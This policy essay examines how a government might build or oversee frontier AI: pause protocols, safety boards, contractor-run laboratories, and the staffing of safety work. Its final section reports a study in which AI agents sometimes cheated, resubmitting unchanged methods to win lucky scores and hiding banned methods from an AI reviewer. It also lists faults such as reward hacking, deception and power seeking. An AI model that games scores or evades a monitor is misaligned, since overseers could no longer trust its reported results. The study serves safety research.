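Under the pause protocols, even a junior engineer could stop a training run by contacting a designated senior colleague, who would carry out the halt. That colleague would have no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the halt in writing within the hour, and longer pauses would need approval from higher up. The President could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the engineer's power to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull, and admits that a saboteur could misuse it.

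The project would make planned stops before and after the main phase of training, before staff used the model internally, and whenever the model received new permissions. At each stop, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing is safe. She doubts that anyone can yet write a sound safety case for models far beyond today's, so she thinks long pauses are likely.

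A board would judge these safety cases, and work could continue only if a supermajority approved. Its members would be civilians with technical expertise, and an act of Congress would make their decisions binding. In the Manhattan Project, by contrast, four physicists advised the committee on nuclear policy but were not full members. Qualified people would be hard to find, because a distinguished career in machine learning is not enough. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. She suggests recruiting from the government's own testing centre and from independent groups such as METR, because the project may have drafted most of the companies' employees.

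Her fourth feature is two internal oversight teams. An audit team would check that staff followed the rules and look for ways the project's safety methods could fail unnoticed. A second team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each planned stop, though there is no established method for doing this. She wants the estimators kept separate from the people who decide what to do about the risk, since a manager who has already chosen to go ahead has a reason to prefer a low number. The auditors would need deep knowledge of AI, which she thinks the government's ordinary inspectors probably lack, and few people have experience in both AI and auditing.

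A geopolitics division would follow the progress of foreign projects and plan for crises, including a coup by people inside the government project. Its analysts would have to infer the state of Chinese AI from signs such as data centres' electricity use and chip smuggling. The teams building the models would have no part in this work, because they could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify moving faster.

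The sixth feature is a verification project, which would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. It would need chip engineers and remote-sensing specialists more than people who train models. Hastings-Woodhouse would place it in a national laboratory, perhaps Sandia, and bring in Nvidia under contract. Because the work would not expose the models, staff could have lighter security clearances and cooperate with foreign colleagues.

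The last feature is a plan for AI systems that do AI research. Safety staff would list research for these systems to do, and the board would limit the systems' authority. The plan would also limit the speed of development. She estimates that if AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing the work, and the reviewers would have to be staff who understand it.

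Together, these features require many people besides those who build the models and make them safe. The project needs qualified board members, auditors, risk estimators and reviewers of dissent, most of whom must be independent of the builders. If it put every available expert on its technical teams, nobody would be left to check them. Most of these features could also work inside a private company, and the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI already do a limited version of the audit. The advantage Hastings-Woodhouse claims specifically for a central project is that one set of rules for pausing would apply to everyone.

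### Whether a state would use its resources for safety

A government can raise more money than any company and can force suppliers to serve it first. Supporters of a government project tend to assume that it would also be more careful, but Aschenbrenner's favourite comparison, the response to Covid, is a reason to doubt this. He recalls that Congress found trillions of dollars for it within weeks in March 2020, but he calls it "late, crude, blunt".

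The goal of the project matters as much as its budget. The Commission's programme would exist to win a race, and its managers would presumably answer to Congress for their speed. A pause would look like failure unless the law that created the project also rewarded caution. The government's dispute with Anthropic is another reason for doubt, because the government used its power as a customer to remove limits the company had placed on its model. The dispute concerned surveillance and weapons, not the loss of human control, and officials can reasonably argue that elected governments should decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. Even so, Anthropic could refuse because it was a separate company. A government engineer with the same objection could only resign or use whatever dissent procedure the project allowed.

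Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with lightly regulated private development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. They credit a national project with a "centralized ability to implement safeguards" and rate its risk of misuse as low, compared with high for private firms. But they rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases, and think a national project is more likely to lead to war or lasting authoritarian rule. These ratings are their own judgements and assume a project that races for global dominance. On that assumption, central control mainly keeps dangerous models away from outsiders and does little to make the models safe.

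Supporters reasonably reply that a state without a commercial rival is free to wait. Private developers have to watch their competitors, and Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single government project would have no such competitor at home and no shareholders to satisfy. It could announce that a certain test result would stop all work, and nobody in the country would gain by ignoring that rule.

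The reply works only if the government's project has no competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the government might achieve this without buying any company, by using the Defense Production Act to take so many advanced chips that nobody else could train a frontier model. People disagree about whether the courts and Congress would allow it. Schneier and Sanders would let private laboratories continue, so the public laboratories they propose could still face competition at home. Political support for a monopoly is also weak. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead official on AI, warned against nationalization in June, even though the proposal then was only for public shareholdings (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

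A national project would still have foreign rivals, and it might alarm them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that other states might respond by racing and taking shortcuts on safety. A government project can therefore remove the commercial pressure to rush while increasing the military pressure. How long it could safely delay would depend on the size of its lead and on whether its leaders believed the staff who told them to stop.

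## The case for mixed public-private arrangements

Mixed arrangements are meant to keep the specialists private employers have already hired, while giving government more say than it would have as a regulator or customer. One design is a partnership in which companies build the models and governments share control. Another is the contractor-operated laboratory. In a third, companies continue to develop models and the government also builds its own.

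### Partnerships in which companies build

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge sets out a plan for the United States and its allies to train frontier models jointly with the leading companies. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads subcontractors from several countries and an ally's access to the technology depends partly on what it pays. The partners would build a very large data centre in the United States, train one frontier model there as a pilot, and expand only if that went well. Governments could later direct the newest chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively for a time. A company that stayed out could still make smaller models but would lose the means to work at the frontier.

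Belfield compares this plan with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. In the table, 1 is the best rank.

| Criterion | What it requires | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and many share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Outsiders cannot steal the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys a model until rigorous tests show it to be safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
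| Non-adversarial | No race tempts developers to take shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | Other states have little reason to respond with force | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Whoever controls the AI is unlikely to turn it against people's rights | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | The project has a fair chance of happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are his own judgements, which he offers as a contribution to an unsettled debate. He expects the allied project to be the safest, partly because the allies make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so they would have a clear lead and could take time to test. A joint project would also have to tell its members when a training run was due and how much computing power it would use, and members would want to discuss the evidence on risk. By contrast, the US government hid the Manhattan Project's funding even from the vice president and Congress.

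However, the members would probably have no vote. Belfield considers unanimous decisions, one vote per state, and votes weighted by money, but thinks all of them risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting the other members, who would be free to leave. Taiwan and the Netherlands could do real damage by leaving, because advanced chips depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. But Belfield concedes that a threat to leave would be hard to believe from the East Asian allies, because they rely on the United States for their defence.

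Belfield does not say who would employ the safety experts. Since the companies would contribute their expertise as partners, they would presumably still employ most of them, while US security agencies decided who could enter the building. Belfield notes that many secure sites admit only citizens. Investigators ask about an applicant's finances, drug use and sexual preferences, and staff may need permission to attend a conference abroad. They work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. He expects such rules to severely damage recruitment and retention, so measures meant to prevent theft of the model could also drive away safety experts.

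*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partnership with a narrower purpose. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, published the paper, whose authors include Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. It calls on governments to find out what hostile states or criminals could do with the most advanced AI, and how a badly aligned model might escape control. Ordinary product testing does not answer these questions, so specialists would have to build some models specifically for their capacity to do harm, much as vaccine researchers work with dangerous pathogens. They could then prepare defences and tell intelligence agencies what signs to look for.

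Companies have little reason to do safety work that is unlikely to be profitable, and they lack the classified intelligence it needs. Governments have the intelligence but not the technical teams. Zelikow and colleagues see no prospect that public bodies will match the companies' money, workforce and accumulated knowledge, so they would give most of the work to companies and leave the civilian AI safety institutes in the lead. Most experts would therefore still work for companies, with smaller groups in the institutes and in national laboratories such as Oak Ridge.

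The institutes would need enough skill to judge how good a company's tests are, but would not have to repeat every one. Zelikow and colleagues want elected governments, not the institutes, to regulate and to decide whether a product's benefits justify its dangers. An institute's findings could still affect a company's liability, because courts often rely on expert analysis in deciding whether a company took reasonable care. If an institute found a catastrophic risk that far outweighed a product's usefulness, the resulting liability might bankrupt even the largest company.

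Under this plan a company would still decide what to do with its own products, within the law. For defence work, however, Zelikow and colleagues read the Defense Production Act as letting the President claim chips ahead of other customers and compel companies to take part. They advise against relying heavily on such force because they want partner companies to be able to prosper if they perform well.

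They also acknowledge that a government which depends on private companies for its defence has an interest in keeping them profitable. This dependence puts the institutes in an awkward position, because one that found a serious fault in its main partner's model would risk its own supply of experts and machines. The plan keeps the evaluators separate from regulators but needs them to work closely with the companies.

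### The contractor-operated laboratory

Los Alamos in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs, shows how such a laboratory works. The federal government owns the land, buildings, equipment and nuclear material. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, sets the laboratory's tasks and pays for them. Since November 2018 a company called Triad National Security has managed the site. Its members are Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System.

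Triad, the contractor that runs Los Alamos National Laboratory, employs the scientists, engineers and safety staff. The government reimburses their wages and other approved costs, so Triad gains little by hiring fewer safety engineers. It earns a management fee that is small beside the laboratory's budget of several billion dollars a year. Part of the fee is fixed, and the rest depends on a yearly rating by the National Nuclear Security Administration. A contractor that does badly can lose some of its fee and eventually the contract, but the staff usually stay. In 2018 most Los Alamos employees moved from the old contractor to Triad and kept doing the same work with the same colleagues, so the laboratory kept their tacit knowledge.

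The NNSA also keeps a field office at the site, where federal employees watch the work and contribute to the yearly rating. Before a nuclear facility operates, Triad's experts must analyse what could go wrong and how to prevent it, and federal officials must approve the analysis. A separate federal body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, posts its own inspectors at Los Alamos, but it can only make recommendations.

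The law gives unusual protection to the experts' judgement of the weapons. Every year the directors of Los Alamos and the two other weapons laboratories report on whether the weapons in their care remain safe and reliable. The law requires cabinet secretaries to pass these reports to the President unchanged. Designers at Los Alamos and at Lawrence Livermore in California also review each other's work, which they can do because both laboratories design weapons.

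If a contractor ran a government-owned AI laboratory, it could pay staff more than the civil service does, although the Energy Department reviews pay plans at its laboratories. Much would depend on the fee, because a contractor rewarded mainly for finishing models on time would have as much reason to hurry as a private firm. The government's field office would also need people able to follow the engineers' work. Government ownership has not prevented serious accidents at nuclear sites.

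An AI company hired to run the laboratory would know what a competitor, the government's own model, could do, and it might steer the laboratory towards methods that suited its own products. Los Alamos avoids much of this problem because it is a federally funded research centre, which works mainly for one government sponsor and is not allowed to compete with private firms for ordinary business. A group of universities could accept the same rule for an AI laboratory more easily than OpenAI could, but it would have less experience of training frontier models.

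### Public capacity beside private companies

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, by Sitaraman and Pascal (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, September 2024), proposes that the government own data centres, organise public data and develop its own models, using its own employees. Private developers would continue to operate, under rules like those for railways and electricity utilities. For example, the government might forbid a company that rents out computing power from also developing models, because the company could favour its own models over its customers'.

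Sitaraman and Pascal claim that an agency that builds AI is also better at evaluating and buying it. Someone who has trained a model can estimate what the work should cost and notice when a seller's promise is implausible. An agency that could do the job itself can also refuse a bad offer more easily, and Sitaraman and Pascal expect companies that know this to charge less and deliver on time. They cite the troubled launch of the Affordable Care Act website and research on how agencies lose knowledge when they rely on consultants. This is reasonable evidence that outsourcing can weaken an agency, but it does not show that building AI models would repair the damage.

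Some proponents of mixed arrangements argue that companies will spend too little on safety research because everyone benefits from it and no company can capture its full value. They conclude that the government needs its own AI capabilities, on which public employees and outside nonprofit researchers could build frontier models and test their safety. If a model develops unexpected dangerous abilities, these proponents would rather have public servants encounter it first, in a closed facility, than company engineers whose employer wants to release it.

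Under this design, the agency would employ its own experts and make the final decisions about its own models, subject to Congress and the President, but it would gain no control over anyone else's models. The utility-style rules concern competition and foreign ownership, so if a company released a model that the agency's experts thought dangerous, the experts could warn people but would need some other law to stop it.

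### Whether the government could hire the staff

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who has worked as a contractor in government computing and in the AI industry, replies almost line by line to Sitaraman and Pascal's proposal. He calls the workforce the biggest hurdle and says they treat it as a problem that more money would solve. They hope for a "more affordable mission-driven staff", but he says no such people exist in AI. To compete with the companies, he argues, the government would have to pay some specialists more than the President earns, and he doubts it could justify this.

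He thinks higher pay would not be enough, because ambitious people also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports them. In his account, government decides slowly, by consensus, and rarely removes poor performers. If an agency trained its own specialists instead, many would leave once they learned what companies would pay them. He considers it "not tractable" for the government to build rival frontier models for safety research, and would rather it earned the companies' trust and worked with their models.

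Lockwood writes from experience and gives little data. He says he is neither an AI expert nor a policy specialist. But recent news makes his worry more plausible. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, lost more than 500 workers in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. President Trump plans to freeze most federal workers' pay in 2027, and Government Executive reports that employee groups expect the freeze to worsen recruitment and retention.

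Lockwood himself provides part of the reply. He admires the Energy Department's laboratories and their decades of work with computer makers through contractors such as UT-Battelle, which runs Oak Ridge. When Congress failed to pass a budget during his time in government computing, his employer, a contractor, kept paying him. A contractor-operated AI laboratory could therefore ease two of the problems he describes, rigid pay and budget shutdowns, though it might still be slow and bureaucratic.

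Lockwood also thinks the government innovates best where there is no commercial interest, citing the moon landings. The threat research that Zelikow and colleagues want is such work. It requires access to classified intelligence, which companies cannot provide on their own, so the mission might attract specialists who would never join a government chatbot project.

Another of Lockwood's objections looks weaker now. Sitaraman and Pascal feared that a contractor might withhold an important product because of a political disagreement, and Lockwood asked when a major technology firm had ever done so. Anthropic came close in 2026 when it refused to lift its limits on military use. Whoever was right in that dispute, a government with some capacity of its own would have depended less on the outcome. Still, these replies mostly support a modest public staff that tests models, advises buyers and does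 secret defensive work. They give much less support to the hope that a government agency could keep pace with frontier developers.

### What public builders have produced

The largest public effort in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and can draw on about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff at its 17 national laboratories. Most of them work for contractors and do not specialise in AI. The mission is meant to give them a shared platform of computers, data and AI models for research, and to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

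Genesis concentrates on models for scientific work such as fusion and materials research, and does not compete with the frontier developers. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to support it. The laboratories are closer to the frontier in hardware. Argonne National Laboratory plans a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Belfield estimated 100,000 of an older, slower Nvidia chip for a data centre of GPT-5's generation. A government laboratory could therefore own a machine large enough to train a recent general-purpose model and still lack people who have trained one.

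The executive order deals more with security, such as vetting users and protecting data, than with alignment. The laboratories' best-known AI safety work is separate from the mission. NNSA specialists have tested Anthropic's models for knowledge that might help someone build a nuclear weapon, and helped the company develop a filter for conversations involving such knowledge.

NSF runs a much smaller programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives university researchers computing power, data and models. It has supported more than 800 projects since January 2024, with help from more than 25 private partners, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. Supercomputing centres at the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run its new operations centre, but NAIRR is still a pilot with no permanent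 legal status. Sitaraman and Pascal had complained that it was too small and depended on computing power from the dominant AI firms, and it still relies on private partners.

The sums are small by industry standards. NSF has announced $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs, whose other members would also contribute. Belfield estimates that a single training run for a model of GPT-5's generation costs at least that much. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official quoted by FedScoop, expects the agency to be "priced out" of the very highest end and wants researchers to stay within "shooting distance" of it. NAIRR's aims include safe and trustworthy AI, and academics can use it to study how models fail, but they will mostly study models below the frontier.

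Switzerland, Singapore and Spain have gone further and produced general language models with public money. The table gives each model's size in weights and, for two of them, the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Model | Who employs the builders | Size | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland, 2025) | Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre | 70 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | Removal of toxic text and personal data before training; tests for biased, toxic and harmful answers |
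| SEA-LION (Singapore, from 2023) | AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore | At first up to 7 billion weights; later versions up to 70 billion, adapted from other developers' models | Tests for toxic language in Southeast Asian languages |
| ALIA (Spain, 2025) | The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public research centre | 40 billion weights, about 9 trillion tokens | Tests for social bias; the first large release had no training to refuse dangerous requests |

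A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per weight per token. For Apertus, the Swiss model, this gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6 × 10²⁴. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵. Apertus therefore used about a third of GPT-4's computation and appeared two and a half years later. The Spanish model used about a ninth. Computation is only a rough guide to ability, since training methods improve, but the companies have also moved far beyond GPT-4 since then.

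The people who built Apertus and ALIA have practised several parts of model design, including choosing data and running a long training job on thousands of chips. That experience would help a government judge a company's account of how it trained a model. But Amodei's objection to safety research on 2023 models also applies to their models, so they have had much less practice with the most serious dangers. Unlike the leading companies, Apertus's developers published the training data and methods along with the weights, so outsiders can trace a fault back to its source.

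Singapore's approach costs less, but its engineers learn less about design. AI Singapore trained its first models, which were small, from scratch. Later versions start from models made by Google, Meta and Alibaba, which the team trains further on Southeast Asian languages. This gives the region a better model than Singapore could probably have afforded alone, but its engineers no longer carry out the main phase of training, where many of a model's abilities and faults originate.

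## Where safety experts work and whether they would move

A government that wants to build frontier models, or even just supervise them closely, needs specialists, most of whom already have jobs. It can hire them away from AI companies, or train new ones who may then leave for those companies. How well either approach works depends on how many specialists exist, who employs them and what would persuade them to move.

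### Counting the experts

The best yearly figures cover people finishing AI doctorates at universities in the United States and Canada. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* takes them from a survey of computing departments. In 2024, 288 of these graduates (about 63%) went to industry, 145 (32%) to universities and nine (2%) to government. The rest included people who were self-employed or out of work. The number going to industry has hardly changed since 2022, while the number staying at universities has nearly doubled. Government recruitment has also grown, from two graduates in 2021.

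These figures cover every branch of AI and only the first job after graduation. Nobody keeps an official count of safety specialists. An informal count from September 2025 estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worldwide work on technical safety, and another 500 in policy, advocacy and similar jobs. Its compiler used an AI research tool to help find organisations, then estimated their staff from their websites and published research.

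| Employer | Technical safety staff, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 |
| METR | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 |
| Apollo Research | 19 |
| OpenAI | 15 |
| University groups, added together | about 125 |

The count is probably too low because it misses people whose safety work is called something else. For example, it lists ten posts at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where a staff member counted about 18.

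Olson (2026), in her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, reached much higher numbers for the companies, in what she calls "a rough estimate". According to *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on the column, she found about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The commentary objects that the column never defines a safety job, which might mean alignment research, policy or dealing with abusive users.

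The two counts for OpenAI, 15 and 200, are only six months apart, so most of the difference must come from the definition. The size of the companies is uncertain too. In July 2026 LinkedIn listed more than 26,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI operation, according to figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Olson's 373 people would be about 1.4% of that total. The safest conclusion is that a few hundred people at a handful of companies do this work, and that the UK has shown a government can build a team similar in size to a single company's.

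Employers in AI safety can find beginners more easily than experienced researchers who can run a project alone and supervise others. Organizers of AI safety research fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. A new agency could therefore fill its junior posts without recruiting from AI companies, but its junior staff would have few experienced colleagues to learn from.

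### Obstacles to a move into government

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. In 2025, OpenAI typically advertised jobs for safety researchers at base salaries of about $300,000 to $450,000, plus shares. The UK AI Security Institute has advertised most of its technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000, including an allowance for technical skills. The General Schedule, the main US federal pay scale, has a maximum just below $200,000. Agencies can pay some specialists outside this scale, but Schneier and Sanders propose civil-service pay even for a national AI laboratory.

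Shares widen the gap. An employee who leaves may lose shares the company has promised but not yet handed over. US conflict-of-interest law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect a company whose shares they own. A safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to government might have to sell their OpenAI shares before helping to evaluate its models, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly.

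Still, the UK institute has recruited dozens of researchers on much lower pay than the companies offer, so money does not decide every case. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its chief scientist. *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, recommends that the US government raise salaries for skilled technical staff and hire faster. It also suggests preparing emergency teams of experts whom the government could borrow in a crisis. Borrowed experts could keep their careers in industry, but may be reluctant to criticise employers they expect to return to.

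Citizenship and security clearance requirements could exclude people who want the job. US law reserves ordinary clearances for citizens, with narrow exceptions. Stanford HAI reports that non-residents, roughly meaning people on temporary visas, earned 55% of US doctorates and 67% of US master's degrees in AI software fields in 2024. The share among working researchers may be quite different, since some graduates go home and others later become citizens. Stanford HAI also expects fewer foreign graduates because the US government has revoked student visas and discouraged foreign students from enrolling. That would leave both companies and government with fewer people to hire.

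Citizens also have to wait for security clearance. In early 2025, a top-secret clearance took about eight months on average, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Frontier developers release several models in that time, so recruits who wait without access to new models will start work with knowledge that is already becoming outdated. The effect of clearance rules on hiring depends on how secret the work is. The UK institute has encouraged people of any nationality to apply, which it probably could not do if all its research were classified.

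Secrecy also limits what researchers can publish. Academics and many industry researchers build their reputations on papers, and a specialist who publishes nothing for five years may find it hard to get another research job. US officials with access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit related writing for government review for the rest of their lives. Current and former staff at AI companies complained in 2024 that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them, too, from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Someone leaving an AI company could have more freedom at an agency that publishes its research, but would probably have less at a classified laboratory. No survey has measured how many safety researchers would refuse a post because of such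 restrictions.

Trust in the employer could help or hurt the government in hiring safety experts. Safety staff have repeatedly left companies they no longer trusted. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024. The newsletter Memorandum reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public warning about global risks. In the same week, Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans, and news came out that the company had disbanded its Mission Alignment team.

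However, people who resign from one company often join another. Jan Leike, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, went to Anthropic in 2024. Many AI workers also distrust the US government at least as much as their own managers. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signatories might work for a civilian testing institute but would be unlikely to join a project under the defence secretary.

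### What company staff asked of government in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories shared Amodei's worry that AI research done by AI could advance faster than humans can control it, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

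The signatories of the letter covered in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* want the means to slow down if it becomes necessary, but they do not call for a pause. They turn to government because no company can slow its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people acting in their own interest both end up worse off.

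Some signatories, including three from OpenAI, were more specific in comments that Mowshowitz collected. Jason Wolfe wanted companies to disclose more about their training runs and their internal use of new models, so that the public could decide how fast AI should advance. Geoff Penington mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. Micah Carroll thought an internationally agreed slowdown or even an indefinite ban might become urgent. All of this requires a government that can set rules and check compliance. In the comments Mowshowitz quotes, no one asks the government to build frontier models itself or says they want to work for it.

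The letter is weak evidence about what most staff think. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, divided each company's signatures by its LinkedIn headcount and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. These headcounts include salespeople and office staff, so the share among researchers may be much higher, but nobody has published it. The signatories also include people who are not safety specialists. The copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

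OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, so signing it did not usually mean defying an employer. An employee could sign it, approve of government coordination and still refuse any government job.

### How many might move

A simple calculation shows how the obstacles add up. Imagine a government that wants to move 1,000 safety specialists into a secure national project. Every input below is an assumption chosen for illustration:

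- 40% of the specialists are not citizens.
- All the citizens get a security clearance within a year, and so do half of the non-citizens.
- A quarter of everyone who is eligible declines because of the pay.

The project starts with 600 citizens and gains 200 of the 400 non-citizens, which makes 800 eligible people. Three quarters of them accept:

(600 + 0.5 × 400) × 0.75 = 600

The second assumption is generous to the government. If no non-citizen could get a clearance, only 450 people would move. The estimate also leaves out concerns about publishing and trust. If each independently deterred a tenth of the 600 who remained, the project would have about 486 people.

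Even 600 may overstate the expertise the project would gain, because people with the best outside offers are the most likely to refuse. Refusals would also break up teams that depend on tacit knowledge. If each specialist independently had a 60% chance of moving, a team of five would have only about an 8% chance of moving intact (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). Colleagues would not decide independently, though, and a respected leader might bring most of a team along. A government would therefore do better to recruit whole teams than to fill posts one at a time.

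### Recruitment and retention at wartime Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project faced similar obstacles and overcame most of them for a while. Robert Oppenheimer began recruiting physicists for Los Alamos in late 1942. The army planned to make them officers, but the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected that good research was impossible under military discipline. The University of California employed the scientists instead, and they remained civilians. Bacher's letter accepting his post also served as his resignation, which would take effect if the army ever took control.

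Pay was not much of an attraction, since the laboratory tried to match what scientists had earned before, adjusting academic salaries from ten months' work to twelve. It was more flexible about nationality than a modern secure site would be. Emilio Segrè, an Italian physicist, led a group there before he became a US citizen in 1944, and a British team that included refugees from Germany arrived from late 1943. One of its members, Klaus Fuchs, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Scientists could not publish their work, but Oppenheimer insisted that they be allowed to discuss it with one another at a weekly meeting.

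Keeping them was harder. Oppenheimer left within months of Japan's surrender, and most of the senior scientists returned to their universities. The laboratory's staff fell from more than 3,000 to about 1,000. Norris Bradbury, the next director, rebuilt it by offering permanent careers and better housing, and some former staff returned as consultants.

The wartime scientists at Los Alamos shared an enemy and expected to leave when the fighting ended, and few had given up much better-paid jobs. A national AI project might have no obvious end date, and private companies would keep trying to hire its staff unless the government shut down the companies' frontier work. Los Alamos is therefore better evidence that a government can assemble experts in an emergency than that it can keep them for a decade. Its managers also made concessions on military control and the employment of foreigners, which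 both matter to AI researchers now.

### Whether AI can replace some of the researchers

These difficulties matter less if safety research needs fewer people. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could correct known faults in other models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). Chen was a fellow in an Anthropic research programme and Kirchner worked for Anthropic, which sells the model behind the agents.

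They chose ten faults that researchers had already learned to measure:

| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an unnecessary advantage |
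| Deception | Under pressure, states something it internally represents as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a measure of success without doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

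For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research. Five other agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a way to retrain a small model, described it in a short paper and submitted the code to another AI system for approval. That system rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, received a score and shared the result with the other four.

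The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. On each test, it is

(trained model's score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five such fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the matching root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one test and none on another, its combined score is zero, so an agent cannot succeed by improving on one test alone. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

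For every fault, the leading method beat the untrained model on another test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the faults in simulated conversations. This is good evidence that the agents changed how the models behaved rather than just learning to pass particular tests.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the ten faults. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training chips, while the researchers received $150. Giving new agents a human idea as a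 starting point did not improve their results.

The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could try a method, see its score and try again, whereas the researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores, so it probably owes something to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as a direct contest between people and machines. They add that researchers at frontier companies might have had stronger ideas with more time and resources.

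In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, versus 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten faults. The study did not test whether such gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

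A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some tried to hide a banned method from the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that pushed harder for a high score might tamper with the scoring or get better at avoiding detection.

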